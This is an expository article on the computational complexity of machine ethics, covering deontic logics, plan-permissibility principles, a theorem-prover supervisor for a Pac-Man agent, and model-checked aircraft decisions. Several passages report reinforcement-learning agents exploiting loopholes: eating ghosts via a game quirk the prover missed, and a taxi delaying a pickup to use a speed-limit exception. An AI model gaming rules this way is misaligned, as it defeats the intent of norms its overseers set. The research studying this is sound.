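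| Description logic ALC | PSPACE-complete, or EXPTIME-complete with general axioms | The same as for K, but general axioms make exponential time unavoidable on some inputs |
| First-order logic | Semi-decidable | No computable time limit is safe, and a search may never end if the goal does not follow |
| Higher-order logic | Undecidable | As for first-order logic at best |

Higher-order logic is not semi-decidable under its standard interpretation, so no program can prove every conclusion that follows from a given set of premises. Provers usually work with a weaker interpretation, under which the logic is semi-decidable.

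Defeasible deontic logic is fast because it restricts the rules a designer can write. In the version Stenseke describes, rules contain only simple statements and their negations, with obligation or permission attached directly to them. The logic's linear running time makes it a candidate for checks that an agent repeats at every step.

Input/output logic represents a norm as a pair (a, x), which means "given a, x is obligatory". The pair is neither true nor false. In the simplest system, a program finds the norms whose conditions follow from the facts, then derives what their conclusions imply.

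Conflicts between norms make this harder. Sun and Robaldo use an example with three rules for a dinner party. If Alice comes, the host must invite Bob. If Bob comes, the host must invite Carol. If Carol comes, the host must not invite Alice. Alice already has an invitation, so applying all three rules gives a contradiction. The logic therefore considers the largest sets of rules that are consistent with the facts. Here there are three such sets, each with two rules:

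| Rules kept | Resulting obligations |
|---|---|
| Alice → Bob, Bob → Carol | Invite Bob and Carol |
| Alice → Bob, Carol → not Alice | Invite Bob |
| Bob → Carol, Carol → not Alice | None |

A cautious program accepts only what all three sets imply, so it invites nobody else. A bolder program accepts what any of them implies, so it invites both Bob and Carol. For both programs, deciding whether to accept a conclusion is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, so it would probably stay hard even for a machine that could answer any NP question in one step. Three rules have eight subsets, but 30 have more than a billion, the same kind of growth as in the search for counterfactuals.

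The complexity also depends on what "permitted" means. In most of the basic systems, checking that the norms do not forbid an action is NP-complete. Sun and Robaldo also analyse a stronger kind of permission, which holds if forbidding the action would make the norms contradict one another in some possible situation. Testing for this kind is at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, because the program must find both the situation and the contradiction.

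Much of the difficulty of modal logic comes from nesting operators inside one another. Sun and Robaldo cite a 1995 result by Halpern that the complexity of satisfiability in K falls to NP-complete when no operator contains another. The rule that a doctor ought not to give p a drug that p is allergic to has no nesting, so a designer with only such rules faces roughly the difficulty of propositional logic. Reasoning about beliefs about beliefs is harder, and adding an operator for common knowledge makes even propositional modal logic EXPTIME-complete. The counterfactual test on the trolley problems used common knowledge among its premises, but DCEC is undecidable even without it.

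### Judging a whole plan

In *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel show how difficult the ethical question alone can be. They judge whole plans because a utilitarian who judged each action separately would have to reject any step that made things temporarily worse, even if it led to the best result.

The scenarios consist of variables with a few possible values, such as the position of a lever, and actions that change those values. Events such as the trolley's advance happen at set times. A utility function gives a score to every action and every fact. The language has no quantifiers or operators for belief or obligation, and a program can simulate any given plan in polynomial time, so differences in difficulty come from the ethical principles.

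The table gives each principle, its complexity and whether it permits diverting the trolley or pushing a man in front of it. In this version, the trolley threatens five people. A harm is any fact with negative utility.

| Principle | A plan is permissible if | Complexity | Switch | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological | None of its actions has negative utility | Linear time | Yes | No |
| Utilitarian | No reachable state has higher total utility than the plan's final state | PSPACE-complete | Yes | Yes |
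| Do no harm | Every harm in the final state would remain, whichever of its actions the agent left out | coNP-complete | No | No |
| Asimovian | No other plan would avoid any of the harms in the final state | PSPACE-complete | No | No |
| Do no instrumental harm | No harm in the final state is a means to a goal | coNP-complete | Yes | No |
| Double effect | No action is bad in itself, the goal includes something good and nothing bad, no harm is a means to it, and the final state has positive total utility | coNP-complete | Yes | No |

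Lindner and colleagues base the Asimovian principle on Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics. The principle also forbids doing nothing in both problems, so a gate that enforced it would block every option.

The deontological check is easy because it only reads the score of each action in the plan. For the three coNP-complete principles, the program has to work out what would have happened without parts of the plan. Lindner and colleagues explain why removing one part at a time is not enough. Suppose an agent switches on a lamp and lights a candle so that an object becomes visible. The light in the room is a means to that goal, but the object stays visible if only one of the two fails to light the room, so the test has to remove both effects together.

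Removing every occurrence at once can also fail to show that an action makes a difference. If an agent presses a toggle switch twice, the lamp ends up as it began, just as it would if neither press had worked. Only removing one press shows that pressing makes a difference. The definition therefore covers every subset of the occurrences, and n occurrences have 2ⁿ subsets.

This test corrects a fault in the 2017 definition of means, which counted a drug's side effect as a means to the cure. Deleting the nausea leaves the cure in place, so the nausea is not a means. But the verdict still depends on how the designer describes the harm. Lindner and colleagues use a single fact for the pushed man, "dead on the track". If a designer used separate facts for his position and his death, deleting the death would leave his body on the track to stop the trolley, so his death would no longer count as a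 means. The double-effect principle would then forbid the push only because the designer had also scored pushing as bad in itself.

This version of double effect also has a weak test of benefit. It requires only that the final state have positive total utility, so a plan that lowers the total from 10 to 1 passes the test. Comparing the plan with doing nothing would correct this and would require only one more simulation, which would not change the complexity class.

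Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's shortcut for planners avoids the subset search by going through the plan once. Lindner and colleagues object that it misses cases where a combination of actions is the cause. The subset search is needed for those cases, so the shortcut is faster partly because it skips them.

The utilitarian and Asimovian principles are harder still to check because doing so requires comparing the plan with everything else the agent could have done. The proof for utilitarianism turns any ordinary planning problem into an ethical one, and deciding whether an ordinary planning problem has a solution is PSPACE-complete.

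1. Take any planning problem, such as whether a robot can stack some crates in a given order, and set the utility of everything in it to zero.
2. Add two facts, g₁ and g₂, which are false at the start and worth 1 each when true.
3. Add one action that can make g₁ true at any time and another that can make g₂ true only when the crates are in order.
4. Make g₁ the new goal, and judge the plan that consists only of making g₁ true. Its final state has a utility of 1.
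5. If the robot can stack the crates, it could also make g₂ true and reach a utility of 2, so the plan is impermissible. If it cannot, 1 is the highest possible utility and the plan is permissible.

A program that could judge this one-step plan could solve any planning problem, so even a very short plan can be hard to judge. Judging a plan needs only polynomial memory, because a program can look for a better outcome one step at a time without storing every state it has visited.

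### Outcomes, rules and character

Stenseke's survey covers a wider range of ethical problems, which he groups by the three main families of ethical theory: consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics.

In consequentialist theories, the morality of an action depends on its outcomes. Stenseke first supposes that an agent can learn the value of any plan by querying a perfect oracle. Choosing the best of n single actions then takes n queries. If the agent may combine actions, there are 2ⁿ − 1 combinations, and if their order also matters, the number grows like n factorial. Four actions give 15 combinations or 64 ordered plans, while ten give 1,023 combinations or 9,864,100 ordered plans.

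Real agents have no oracle and must predict outcomes themselves. One method uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of which events influence which others, with a probability for each influence. Calculating exact probabilities in an arbitrary network, or approximating them with a guaranteed accuracy, is NP-hard (at least as hard as every problem in NP). If the network forms a simple chain, the calculation takes only polynomial time. Planning is harder when the agent sees only part of its surroundings. Finding the best policy is then PSPACE-complete for a limited number of steps and undecidable for an unlimited number.

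Rule-based ethics looks easier because a machine that stores "in situation X, do Y" can act almost at once, provided that it recognises X and that Y is right in every instance of X. Stenseke uses the Golden Rule to show how the work increases when the machine must also justify its rule. Checking n actions against p of the machine's own preferences takes np comparisons, and checking them against p preferences for each of o other people takes npo. With 20 actions, 10 preferences and 50 people, the totals are 200 and 10,000. Both are manageable, but the larger check requires data on the preferences of all 50 people.

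Rules for a whole community can be much harder to find. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which nobody gains by changing only their own strategy. Every finite game has one, but no known method always finds one in polynomial time, and finding one that gives the greatest total benefit is NP-hard. A shared signal, such as a traffic light, can make coordination easier, because equilibria that rely on such signals take polynomial time to find. Finding the best of these is still NP-hard for many games with compact descriptions. Stenseke calls the common claim that deontology is computationally simpler than its rivals "simply false" in many cases.

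Virtue ethics concerns character and practical wisdom, which are difficult to specify as a computation. Stenseke therefore analyses one ability that a virtuous agent needs, learning from examples. Suppose an agent considers a finite set H of possible rules, one of which is correct. To learn a rule with an error rate of at most ε, and a chance of failure of at most δ, it is enough to see this many random examples:

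n = (1/ε) ln(|H|/δ)

For about a million possible rules (2²⁰), an error rate of 5 percent and a 1 percent chance of failure, the formula gives about 370 examples. The number is small because it grows only with the logarithm of the number of rules. But the formula leaves out the time needed to find a rule that fits the examples, and finding one is NP-hard for some kinds of rules. It also assumes that somebody has labelled the examples correctly, which requires a moral judgement for a virtue such as courage.

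Stenseke finds that most problems in all three families are hard to solve efficiently and concludes that "perfect moral machines are impossible". This conclusion assumes that P and NP differ, which is conjectured but unproven, and that a "perfect" machine must efficiently find exact solutions for inputs of every size. It does not rule out a machine that always finds the best of 12 treatments.

### Three algorithms in one simulated environment

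Stenseke had also tested the difference between rules and calculation in an experiment. *Assessing the Time Efficiency of Ethical Algorithms* (Stenseke and Balkenius, 2022) compared three algorithms in simulated environments with ten situations each. Every situation offered several actions, each with a fixed value drawn at random from the whole numbers between −40 and +40. The algorithms did not know the values at the start and learned them by acting, making 300 decisions each.

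- ConsExplore tries every action in a situation, then compares all the recorded values each time the situation returns and chooses the highest.
- ConsExploit takes the first action it finds with a positive value, or one above a set threshold.
- ConsExploreDeo explores as ConsExplore does, but once it has found the best action it stores a rule, "in this situation, do this", and afterwards simply follows it.

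ConsExplore, ConsExploreDeo and ConsExploit all approached their best average results after about 100 decisions. ConsExplore and ConsExploreDeo reached the optimal values, while ConsExploit reached only satisfactory ones but was much faster than ConsExplore. ConsExploreDeo used one twentieth of the resources of ConsExplore. Stenseke and Balkenius measured resource use in program steps, counting each step as one unit, rather than in seconds.

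The experiment is sometimes relevant to deontology, but none of its algorithms is purely deontological. The stored rule records the result of a consequentialist calculation, so it would prescribe lying or killing if that had scored highest. The rule saves computation mostly because situations repeat. With 300 decisions and ten situations, each situation occurs 30 times on average, and its values never change. The rule would save nothing in a situation that occurred only once, and it could prescribe the wrong action if the values changed. The algorithms also learn that an action is harmful by performing it, which is harmless in a simulation but unacceptable in a hospital.

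Stenseke and Balkenius note that earlier theoretical results conflict. Reynolds found in 2005 that both consequentialist and deontological evaluation take exponential time in the worst case, whereas Lindner and colleagues found that deontological evaluation takes linear time. The results probably differ because the analyses formalise different tasks. Lindner and colleagues give the program a score for every action in advance, so it does not have to work out whether an action is wrong.

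### From the worst case to practice

Worst-case complexity describes the hardest inputs, which may be rare or artificial. The proof about utilitarian plans relies on encoding an arbitrary planning problem within an ethical one. An evacuation in which several robots share two lifts might contain a hard planning problem, but a choice between two painkillers is unlikely to.

Size matters too. Suppose a program tests a plan for avoidable harm by simulating every version of it with some actions left out, at one millisecond per version:

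| Actions in the plan | Versions | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 milliseconds |
| 10 | 1,024 | about 1 second |
| 20 | about 1 million | 17 minutes |
| 30 | about 1.1 billion | 12 days |

Worst-case growth in computation matters little for a robot whose plans never exceed ten actions. If a hospital uses a fixed set of propositional rules containing 15 statements, a program has to check at most 32,768 combinations of truth values, however many patients the hospital treats. If the program already has the truth value of each statement, it can evaluate the rules without any search.

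Longer plans may also be feasible to check if few of their actions can affect a harm. If only five of 30 actions can do so, directly or through other actions, the program needs to try just 32 versions. Stenseke points out that many NP-hard problems are like this, with running time that grows explosively in one part of the input but only polynomially in its overall size. Whether such a problem is practical to solve depends on whether that part stays small in the cases the machine will meet, which cannot be determined from the problem's complexity class.

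Fast results on small examples do not show how long it would take to check a plan with 30 actions. The trolley plans in Lindner and colleagues' analysis contain one action, so there are only two outcomes to compare, and even the PSPACE-complete principles are trivial to check.

Complexity classes do not predict which of two small tests will run faster. ShadowProver's tests for harmful means ran faster than Pellet's test of the hospital scenario, although only Pellet's logic is decidable. A polynomial-time program can also be too slow to be practical. For example, a program that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps needs more than 10³⁰ steps for an input of size 2.

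### Whether an ethical theory may require the impossible

Stenseke thinks these limits should also matter to moral philosophy. He proposes a "Moral Tractability Thesis", according to which moral thinking and behaviour are subject to the limits of tractable computation. A theory meant to guide action should then set only problems that its followers can solve with the time, memory and knowledge they have. The idea resembles the principle, associated with Kant, that "ought" implies "can". If nobody can work out which plan is best, it seems unreasonable to blame someone for failing to choose it.

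Many consequentialists would reply that a theory can state what makes an action right without being a procedure for making decisions. A utilitarian may hold that the right plan is the one with the best outcome, yet advise people to follow simple rules because they do worse when they try to calculate outcomes. On this view, the PSPACE result is a reason not to use utilitarianism as an algorithm, but no reason to think it false. Stenseke asks what use a moral theory is if it cannot inform decisions. Such a theory could still inform them indirectly, for instance when a hospital compares two triage rules by how last year's patients fared under each.

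The reply works for the theory, but if a machine's gate checks a simple rule instead of the theory, the designer has to argue separately that following the rule leads to good enough outcomes.

A worst-case complexity result does not by itself excuse a machine under the principle that "ought implies can". The principle applies to a particular agent facing a particular decision, while a complexity class describes how a problem's difficulty grows with the size of its input. A machine may have a good excuse for overlooking the best of a billion plans, but the PSPACE-hardness of the general problem does not excuse it for overlooking the better of two painkillers.

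## Running a rule-based prover inside an agent's control loop

Reasoning in defeasible deontic logic is fast enough for a machine to call a theorem prover before every move. Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues tested this on Pac-Man in *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies* (2022). They attached a "normative supervisor" to an agent already trained to play the game. At each step, the supervisor calls the theorem prover SPINdle and removes forbidden moves from the agent's options.

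Pac-Man moves through a maze eating food pellets while two ghosts wander at random. Touching a ghost normally loses the game, but eating a power pellet makes the ghosts "scared" for a time, and eating a scared ghost earns 200 points, as much as 20 food pellets. The ethical rule is that Pac-Man must not eat ghosts. The agent learned the game by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives rewards and estimates how much reward each action will eventually bring. It uses these estimates to choose its actions, so an unsupervised agent learns to hunt ghosts for the points.

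### Facts, rules and exceptions

A set of premises in this logic is called a theory. A hospital's theory could contain all the available kinds of premise:

- A fact is a simple statement or its negation, such as "p is allergic to d".
- A strict rule (→) has no exceptions. If a drug is amoxicillin, it is a penicillin.
- A defeasible rule (⇒) holds unless something overrides it. If p is allergic to d, giving d to p is forbidden.
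- A defeater (⇝) can block a defeasible rule but cannot create an obligation. If p is having supervised desensitisation treatment with d, the prohibition no longer applies.
- A priority (>) settles which of two conflicting rules wins. If another rule obliges the doctor to give d during the treatment, and it ranks above the allergy rule, the doctor must give d.

A defeasible conclusion holds if at least one applicable rule supports it and every rule for the opposite fails, either because one of its conditions is not met or because a stronger applicable rule overrides it. When two opposing rules apply and neither ranks higher, neither conclusion follows.

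The supervisor allows every move that SPINdle does not prove forbidden. Unlike a first-order prover, SPINdle always finishes, so if it proves no prohibition, the theory contains no winning argument for one. The theory may still be incomplete.

### One move, from "do not eat ghosts" to "do not go north"

The agent can go north, south, east or west, or stop. Eating a ghost is not one of these actions, so the designers had to add rules that connect the moves to the prohibition. Suppose Pac-Man is in column 2, row 3, and a scared ghost is two squares to the north, in column 2, row 5. The supervisor translates this into three facts: pacman₂,₃, ghost₂,₅ and scared. SPINdle then reasons as follows, with O again meaning "it is obligatory that".

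1. A strict rule, pacman₂,₃ and ghost₂,₅ → inNorthRange, applies. If Pac-Man goes north, the ghost could enter the same square.
2. The ethical rule, ⇒ O¬eat, has no conditions, so it always applies. Nothing opposes it, and O¬eat holds.
3. A third rule links the two: scared, inNorthRange and O¬eat ⇒ O¬North. All its conditions now hold.
4. No rule supports going north, so O¬North holds.

The supervisor deletes "north", and the policy chooses the best of the remaining moves. The ghost might have turned away, but Neufeld and colleagues are deliberately cautious and treat any move that could lead to eating a ghost as if it would.

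Designers can change the agent's ethics by editing only the rules. To create a "vegetarian" Pac-Man, which may eat orange ghosts but not blue ones, they removed the prohibition on eating orange ghosts and left the trained policy unchanged.

### Why the time is linear, and what the logic leaves out

Neufeld and colleagues rely on a 2013 result that all the conclusions of such a theory can be computed in time proportional to its size, measured as the number of rules plus the number of times statements occur in them. This is possible because a program can handle each occurrence of a statement just once. For each rule, it counts the conditions it has not yet proved. Whenever it proves a statement, it lowers the count of every rule that has this statement as a condition, and a rule applies when its count is zero. If it finds that a condition cannot be proved, it discards every rule with that condition.

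This works because the logic has no premises of the form "A or B", which would make the program explore both possibilities. Conflicts do not multiply the work either, because two equally ranked rules that conflict block each other. Input/output logic with constraints, by contrast, compares the different sets of rules that could be kept.

The drawback is that the logic has no quantifiers and cannot place one belief or intention inside another. It could include a statement such as "the agent intends harm", but only as a single unit, and another program would have to establish whether it was true. It could not work out what one person knows about another's plans, as the gun-locking example required. Most of the reasoning needed to apply the doctrine of double effect would therefore have to be done before SPINdle began.

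As in the description logic ALC, every general rule also needs a separate copy for each case. "The ghost is within reach if Pac-Man goes north" is one rule about any two positions, but SPINdle needs a separate rule for each pair of squares. The maze is a 20 by 11 grid of 220 squares. For each of Pac-Man's squares and each of the five moves, each of the two ghosts could be in up to five relevant places. That makes up to 11,000 rules, although walls and edges eliminate many of them.

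A rule with k variables that can each stand for n things has nᵏ copies. The hospital's rule about sprays mentions two patients, a drug and a ward, so it would need a million copies for 100 patients and 100 drugs on one ward. SPINdle's running time would still be linear in the size of the theory, but the theory would grow with the cube of the number of patients if each patient brought a new drug.

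Neufeld and colleagues avoid most of this growth by generating rules on demand. When Pac-Man arrives at a square, the supervisor writes only the position rules for that square, at most 50 of the 11,000. They found this faster than generating every rule in advance and having SPINdle process them all, though they give no times. In the dissertation *Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2023), Neufeld adds that a theory full of unused rules is also hard for a person to read.

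Leaving out rules is safer here than in Sledgehammer, whose premise filter can discard facts the proof needs. The supervisor drops a rule only when one of its conditions is known to be false, so the dropped rule cannot support or block a conclusion. But the ordinary program that selects the rules now does part of the reasoning, and a bug in it could make a forbidden move look permitted.

### When every move is forbidden

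Sometimes no move complies, for example when scared ghosts approach from both ends of a corridor. The supervisor then looks for the lesser evil. For each available move, it adds the assumption that the move is obligatory, runs SPINdle again and reads the prover's log. The move's score is the number of rules that applied minus the number that the assumption defeated. The supervisor passes the highest-scoring move or moves to the policy, which breaks any tie.

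This takes one extra run per move, so at most five extra runs. Three should be enough in the game that forbids eating any ghost. Neufeld and colleagues argue that Pac-Man can lack a permitted move only in a dead end or in a passage with two exits, where the options are to stop or take one of the exits.

The fallback also handles duties that arise from a violation. In one variant, if Pac-Man eats a ghost, it must do so standing still. In one situation, a scared ghost was directly to the east and another was around a corner to the north-west. Under the original theory, stopping, going east and going west were equally bad. With the added rule, going east or west broke two rules and stopping broke only one, so the supervisor recommended stopping.

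Neufeld uses the same counting method to protect blue ghosts more than orange ones by adding a second rule against eating blue ghosts. Over 1,000 games, Pac-Man ate an average of 0.002 blue ghosts and 0.034 orange ones per game. This works, but the score depends on how the designer divides up the rules. Under a hospital code with one rule against killing patients and five about record-keeping, a death would score better than a badly kept record. The designer would have to duplicate or weight rules to prevent that.

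### The time for each decision

The tests ran on a laptop with a 1.60 GHz Intel i5-8250U processor and 8 GB of memory. With the theory rarely exceeding 50 rules, Neufeld and colleagues report these times for the game in which all ghosts are off limits:

| Task | Average | Range |
|---|---|---|
| SPINdle's ordinary check | 1.1 ms | up to 97 ms |
| Lesser-evil fallback | 45.6 ms | 15 to 114 ms |

The slowest ordinary check took almost 90 times as long as the average. The size of the theory can hardly explain that, so the cause may have been a pause elsewhere in the software. The fallback took 45.6 milliseconds, although its three prover runs would take only 3.3 milliseconds at the speed of an ordinary check. Most of the time must therefore have gone on something else, perhaps preparing the modified theories and reading the logs. Estimating the fallback's running time from the ordinary check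 alone would give a figure more than ten times too low.

Neither the papers nor the dissertation gives the total time for a move or a game. The 1.1 milliseconds cover generating conclusions, but apparently not translating the game into facts and rules. A won game without ghosts is worth 1,470 points minus one for each move, so the stated maximum of 1,370 corresponds to 100 moves. SPINdle would need roughly 0.11 seconds to generate the conclusions for all of them.

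The dissertation also describes a slower way to check moves that can handle more kinds of rules. The fast method checks which moves are forbidden, so it works poorly for duties that several actions could fulfil. Suppose a robot must relieve a patient's pain and either of two drugs would work. The fast method cannot conclude "give one or the other". If the designer adds rules that make each drug obligatory, the theory becomes inconsistent, because the robot can perform only one action at a time.

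The slower method checks whether any obligation would remain unmet if the robot performed a given action. Giving either drug passes, and doing nothing fails. This method needs a separate SPINdle run for every available action at every step, but if every action fails, the supervisor can count the violations without running SPINdle again. Neufeld used it for a small game about a travelling merchant and used the faster method for the thousands of Pac-Man games.

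### What happened in 1,000 games

The supervisor first appeared in *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, by Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues. The paper reports tests of 100 games each but gives no running times. The later tests used 1,000 games for each set of rules, after 250 training games. They included a "hungry" policy, which had learned to chase scared ghosts, and a "safe" policy, which avoided all ghosts because it had learned without distinguishing scared ones from dangerous ones.

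| Policy and rules | Games won | Average score | Blue ghosts eaten per game | Orange ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry, no supervisor | 90.9% | 1,607.6 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Hungry, no ghosts allowed | 90.7% | 1,209.9 | 0.023 | 0.02 |
| Hungry, only orange ghosts allowed | 89.3% | 1,343.8 | 0 | 0.79 |
| Safe, no supervisor | 90.5% | 1,208.1 | 0.007 | 0.06 |
| Safe, no ghosts allowed | 91.4% | 1,216.7 | 0.005 | 0.015 |

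With the hungry policy, the supervisor cut ghosts eaten from 1.74 to 0.043 per game and barely affected how often Pac-Man won. The score fell mostly because Pac-Man earned fewer points from eating ghosts. According to the supervisor's records, whenever Pac-Man ate a ghost in games that forbade it, he was already in a position where he couldn't avoid it. The safe policy ate few ghosts even without a prover, so different training could also achieve much of the improvement.

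The supervisor looks only one move ahead, so it does not steer Pac-Man away from a corridor where two ghosts will soon make a violation unavoidable. Neufeld compares this to a self-driving car that plans a route without information about the local rules and reaches a private road at the end of a one-way street, where it can only trespass or reverse illegally.

One remedy is to forbid moves that could lead to a violation later. Neufeld and colleagues banned Pac-Man from the squares with power pellets, so that the ghosts would never become scared. Pac-Man then ate no ghosts but won only 13.9 percent of its games. The policy still ranked the forbidden squares highest, and the next-ranked move was sometimes to stand still until a ghost arrived. When a stricter version banned whole regions that also contained food, Pac-Man could not win.

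The same problem appeared in a smaller maze with one ghost. Supervision reduced the number of ghosts eaten from 0.851 per game to zero, but the share of games won fell from 68.5 to 46.6 percent. The agent won less often because it had learned to play with all moves available and the supervisor then ruled some out, not because of SPINdle's running time.

### Letting the prover teach the agent

If the agent learns the rules during training, it can plan around them and may need the prover less often afterwards. Neufeld first tried the obvious method of removing forbidden moves during training as well. The second method, norm-guided reinforcement learning, leaves every move available and uses the prover to punish violations:

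1. The agent tries a move.
2. The prover checks that single move. The agent receives −1 if it breaks a rule and 0 if it does not.
3. The agent updates two estimates for the move, one of future reward in the game and one of future violations.
4. To choose a move by strict priority, it keeps those with the fewest expected violations and takes the most rewarding of them.

Neufeld proves that the size of the punishment does not matter under strict priority, because no reward can outweigh a violation. A second version adds the two estimates with a suitable weight. In the small maze, both versions learned the same behaviour. The table compares the training methods with and without the prover checking moves afterwards.

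| Training | Prover used afterwards | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | 68.5% | 441.7 | 0.851 |
| Ordinary | Yes | 46.6% | 25.2 | 0 |
| Forbidden moves removed | No | 54.8% | 223.4 | 0.478 |
| Forbidden moves removed | Yes | 80.5% | 417.4 | 0.138 |
| Violations punished | No | 82.0% | 433.7 | 0.142 |
| Violations punished | Yes | 86.3% | 448.2 | 0.001 |

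Removing forbidden moves did not teach the agent to avoid them. Because it had never tried them, their estimated values stayed at the initial zero, higher than the estimates for permitted moves when those were negative. Even with the prover switched on, this agent ate ghosts by exploiting a quirk of the game. If Pac-Man and a ghost reach a power pellet at the same moment, the ghost becomes scared and Pac-Man eats it in a single step. The ghost was not scared when the prover checked the move, so the move was legal and triggered no violation report.

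Punishing violations worked much better, and the agent learned to avoid some of the traps. In the full-size maze, it ate 0.034 ghosts per game with no prover running, compared with 0.043 for the ordinary hungry agent under supervision. Using the prover after training as well reduced the punished agent's rate to 0.021.

The full-size maze has too many situations for the agent to store an estimate for each one, so it calculated its estimates from a few features, such as the number of scared ghosts one step away. When Neufeld permitted eating blue ghosts but not orange ones, the agent went on avoiding both because the features did not distinguish the colours. With separate features for each colour, it ate blue ghosts freely but also ate an average of 0.02 orange ones per game. The version with strict priority did even worse in this maze, staying in its starting position, where it could not break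 any rule.

Training moves the proving earlier but does not remove it. If each check takes 1.1 milliseconds, SPINdle needs about 37 minutes for two million training steps. If the rules change, the agent must be retrained from the beginning, whereas a supervisor can use the new rules at the next move.

### Storing the prover's answers

Punishing every violation equally creates another problem. The merchant in Neufeld's other game must stay out of dangerous areas, but must negotiate by giving up its goods if it is attacked in one. When the only way home led through a dangerous area, the trained merchant fought, because fighting and negotiating carried the same penalty of −1 and fighting let it keep its goods.

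Neufeld solves this by also storing the number of violations for each move, which the slower checking method provides with almost no extra computation. Among moves with equally good prospects for future compliance, the agent takes the one that breaks the fewest rules now, so the merchant negotiates. After training, the agent can mostly look up the stored number instead of calling the prover. A designer could also call the prover only when the stored number is above zero, to produce a report.

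The stored numbers are exact for the situations and moves that the agent tried in training. All others keep their initial value of zero, which is also the value for full compliance, so an unchecked move looks safe. In a large environment, it is hard to test every case in training. The 97 food pellets alone, each either present or eaten, allow about 1.6 × 10²⁹ combinations. Marking untested moves as "unknown" at the start and calling the prover for them would be safer, but an agent in unfamiliar surroundings would then need the prover most of the time.

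A trained agent also has a different aim from a supervised one. The supervisor blocks any violation that the agent can avoid at the next step, whatever happens later. Neufeld's trained merchant minimises expected violations over the whole journey, with later ones counting for less. On one map, it entered a dangerous area it could have avoided, because the detour would have forced it through two others. Someone who thinks that rules may be broken to prevent a larger number of violations will approve of this, but someone who regards a prohibition as binding at each moment will object that training has changed the ethical principle as well as the computation needed to apply it.

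### Restraining bolts and the Pinocchio pipeline

Some rules concern sequences of events, such as a duty to report a mistake before starting the next task. A restraining bolt handles these by translating the rule into an automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed set of states as events occur. The agent receives extra rewards or punishments according to the automaton's state. In the dissertation, Neufeld described the temporal logic behind this technique as a promising way to express duties that arise when an agent breaks another rule, and later work developed the idea into normative restraining bolts.

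A restraining bolt replaces the call to a prover with one step of an automaton, which takes very little time. Most of the computation happens earlier, in building the automaton, whose size can be doubly exponential in the length of the rule in the worst case, and in training the agent with it. The automaton must keep running after training because the right action can depend on what has already happened. In deep reinforcement learning, where a neural network estimates the value of each action, the automaton's current state becomes another input to the network. The network's estimates may still be wrong in situations unlike those in its training, so a correct automaton does not guarantee that the agent will follow the rule.

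*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) keeps Neufeld's separate estimates of reward and violations but replaces SPINdle with a debate. Each stakeholder has an "avatar", a small set of rules that produces arguments about whether a norm applies. In one example, a taxi has stopped on the road, which is normally forbidden. The taxi company's avatar produces the argument that taxis are exempt, and the police's avatar produces the counterargument that there is a parking space nearby. A program accepts the arguments that no other argument attacks, rejects the ones that accepted arguments attack, and repeats this on the remaining arguments until nothing changes. In this case it accepts the counterargument and rejects the exemption, so the taxi receives −1.

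The avatars evaluate an action after it happens, so they cannot prevent a violation during training. Once training ends, the designer can remove them, which keeps the stakeholders' reasoning private. An investigator can reconnect them after an accident to find out which norms applied. The agent can also learn to respond when a person switches an existing norm on or off, so this does not require retraining, though adding a new norm does.

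Training for two million steps took about ten minutes in Python on an Intel i5 processor, or about 0.3 milliseconds per step, including the game, the learning and the judging. The test was small, with a 10-by-10 grid, three norms and two stakeholders. In a separate measurement, settling a debate with 2,000 arguments and 13,000 attacks took 6 milliseconds on average. After training, the agent only compares its stored estimates.

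In two versions of the taxi game, the agent learned to finish without violations and with the best or nearly the best possible reward. Violations are still possible, because the agent will choose an action even when every option breaks a norm. Alcaraz also tested a more tolerant agent, which may accept a small number of expected violations to gain more reward. It took a short cut across the pavement, committing one violation.

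One taxi got around a speed limit without violating it. The limit had an exception for taxis running late with a passenger in the evening. In a version of the game where waiting for the passenger carried no penalty, the taxi delayed the pickup until evening and then drove fast. Calling a prover before every move would not have prevented this, because each move was permitted when the taxi made it. Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance and proposes ways to reduce it. Neufeld and colleagues had seen something similar in their Pac-Man tests. When a first violation gave Pac-Man permission to eat more ghosts, it ended up in more situations where that violation was unavoidable.

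## Proving properties in advance and checking less at run time

If a designer can prove that a machine's decision procedure always satisfies an ethical policy, the machine does not need to run a theorem prover. It can follow the procedure, which may only involve comparing a few numbers. Unlike the estimates a machine learns in training, a proof holds in every situation the designer has modelled.

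Model checking is a common tool for such proofs. A program explores every state that a system can reach and looks for one that breaks a stated property. If it finds one, it reports how the system got there. Otherwise, the property holds throughout the model.

### An aircraft that chooses the least bad plan

In *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances* (2013), Dennis, Fisher and colleagues applied model checking to ethical decisions by unmanned aircraft. They wrote the aircraft's decision-making software in a language called ETHAN. An ETHAN agent normally follows plans that already comply with the Rules of the Air, aviation's equivalent of traffic law. It considers ethics only when it has no plan or its plan has failed. A separate planner then proposes alternatives and labels each with the ethical concerns it might violate. A policy ranks the concerns by number, with higher numbers for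 worse violations.

In one scenario, the aircraft is low on fuel and cannot find a safe place to land. The planner offers three options:

| Landing site | Concerns at risk, with their ranks |
|---|---|
| Field with people in it | People (5), low-flying rule (2) |
| Field with overhead power lines | Critical infrastructure (4), objects on the ground (3), low-flying rule (2), own aircraft (1) |
| Empty public road | Critical infrastructure (4), low-flying rule (2) |

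The agent compares the worst violations first, which rules out the field with people. The other two sites tie at rank 4, so the agent moves down the ranks until they differ. Landing at the site with power lines adds a violation at rank 3, so the agent lands on the road. This takes a few comparisons and no proof search.

The model checking covered a different scenario, in which another aircraft approaches head-on. The agent has turned right, as the rules require, but the two aircraft are still on a collision course. The remaining options are to turn left, return to base or make an emergency landing. The model checker let the other aircraft appear or disappear at any point and tried every order in which the plans could succeed or fail. It confirmed for each of the four concerns that whenever the agent's chosen plan violates that concern, every plan it has not yet tried violates something at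 least as bad. Verifying each of these four properties took between 21 and 25 seconds and involved 54 states, on a 3.06 GHz iMac with 4 GB of memory.

These properties are slightly weaker than "the agent always chooses the best plan". In the low-fuel scenario, an agent that landed among the power lines would satisfy properties of the same form, because the road also risks a violation at rank 4. Dennis and colleagues point out that further properties can show that the agent picks the most ethical option, but each property needs another run of the model checker.

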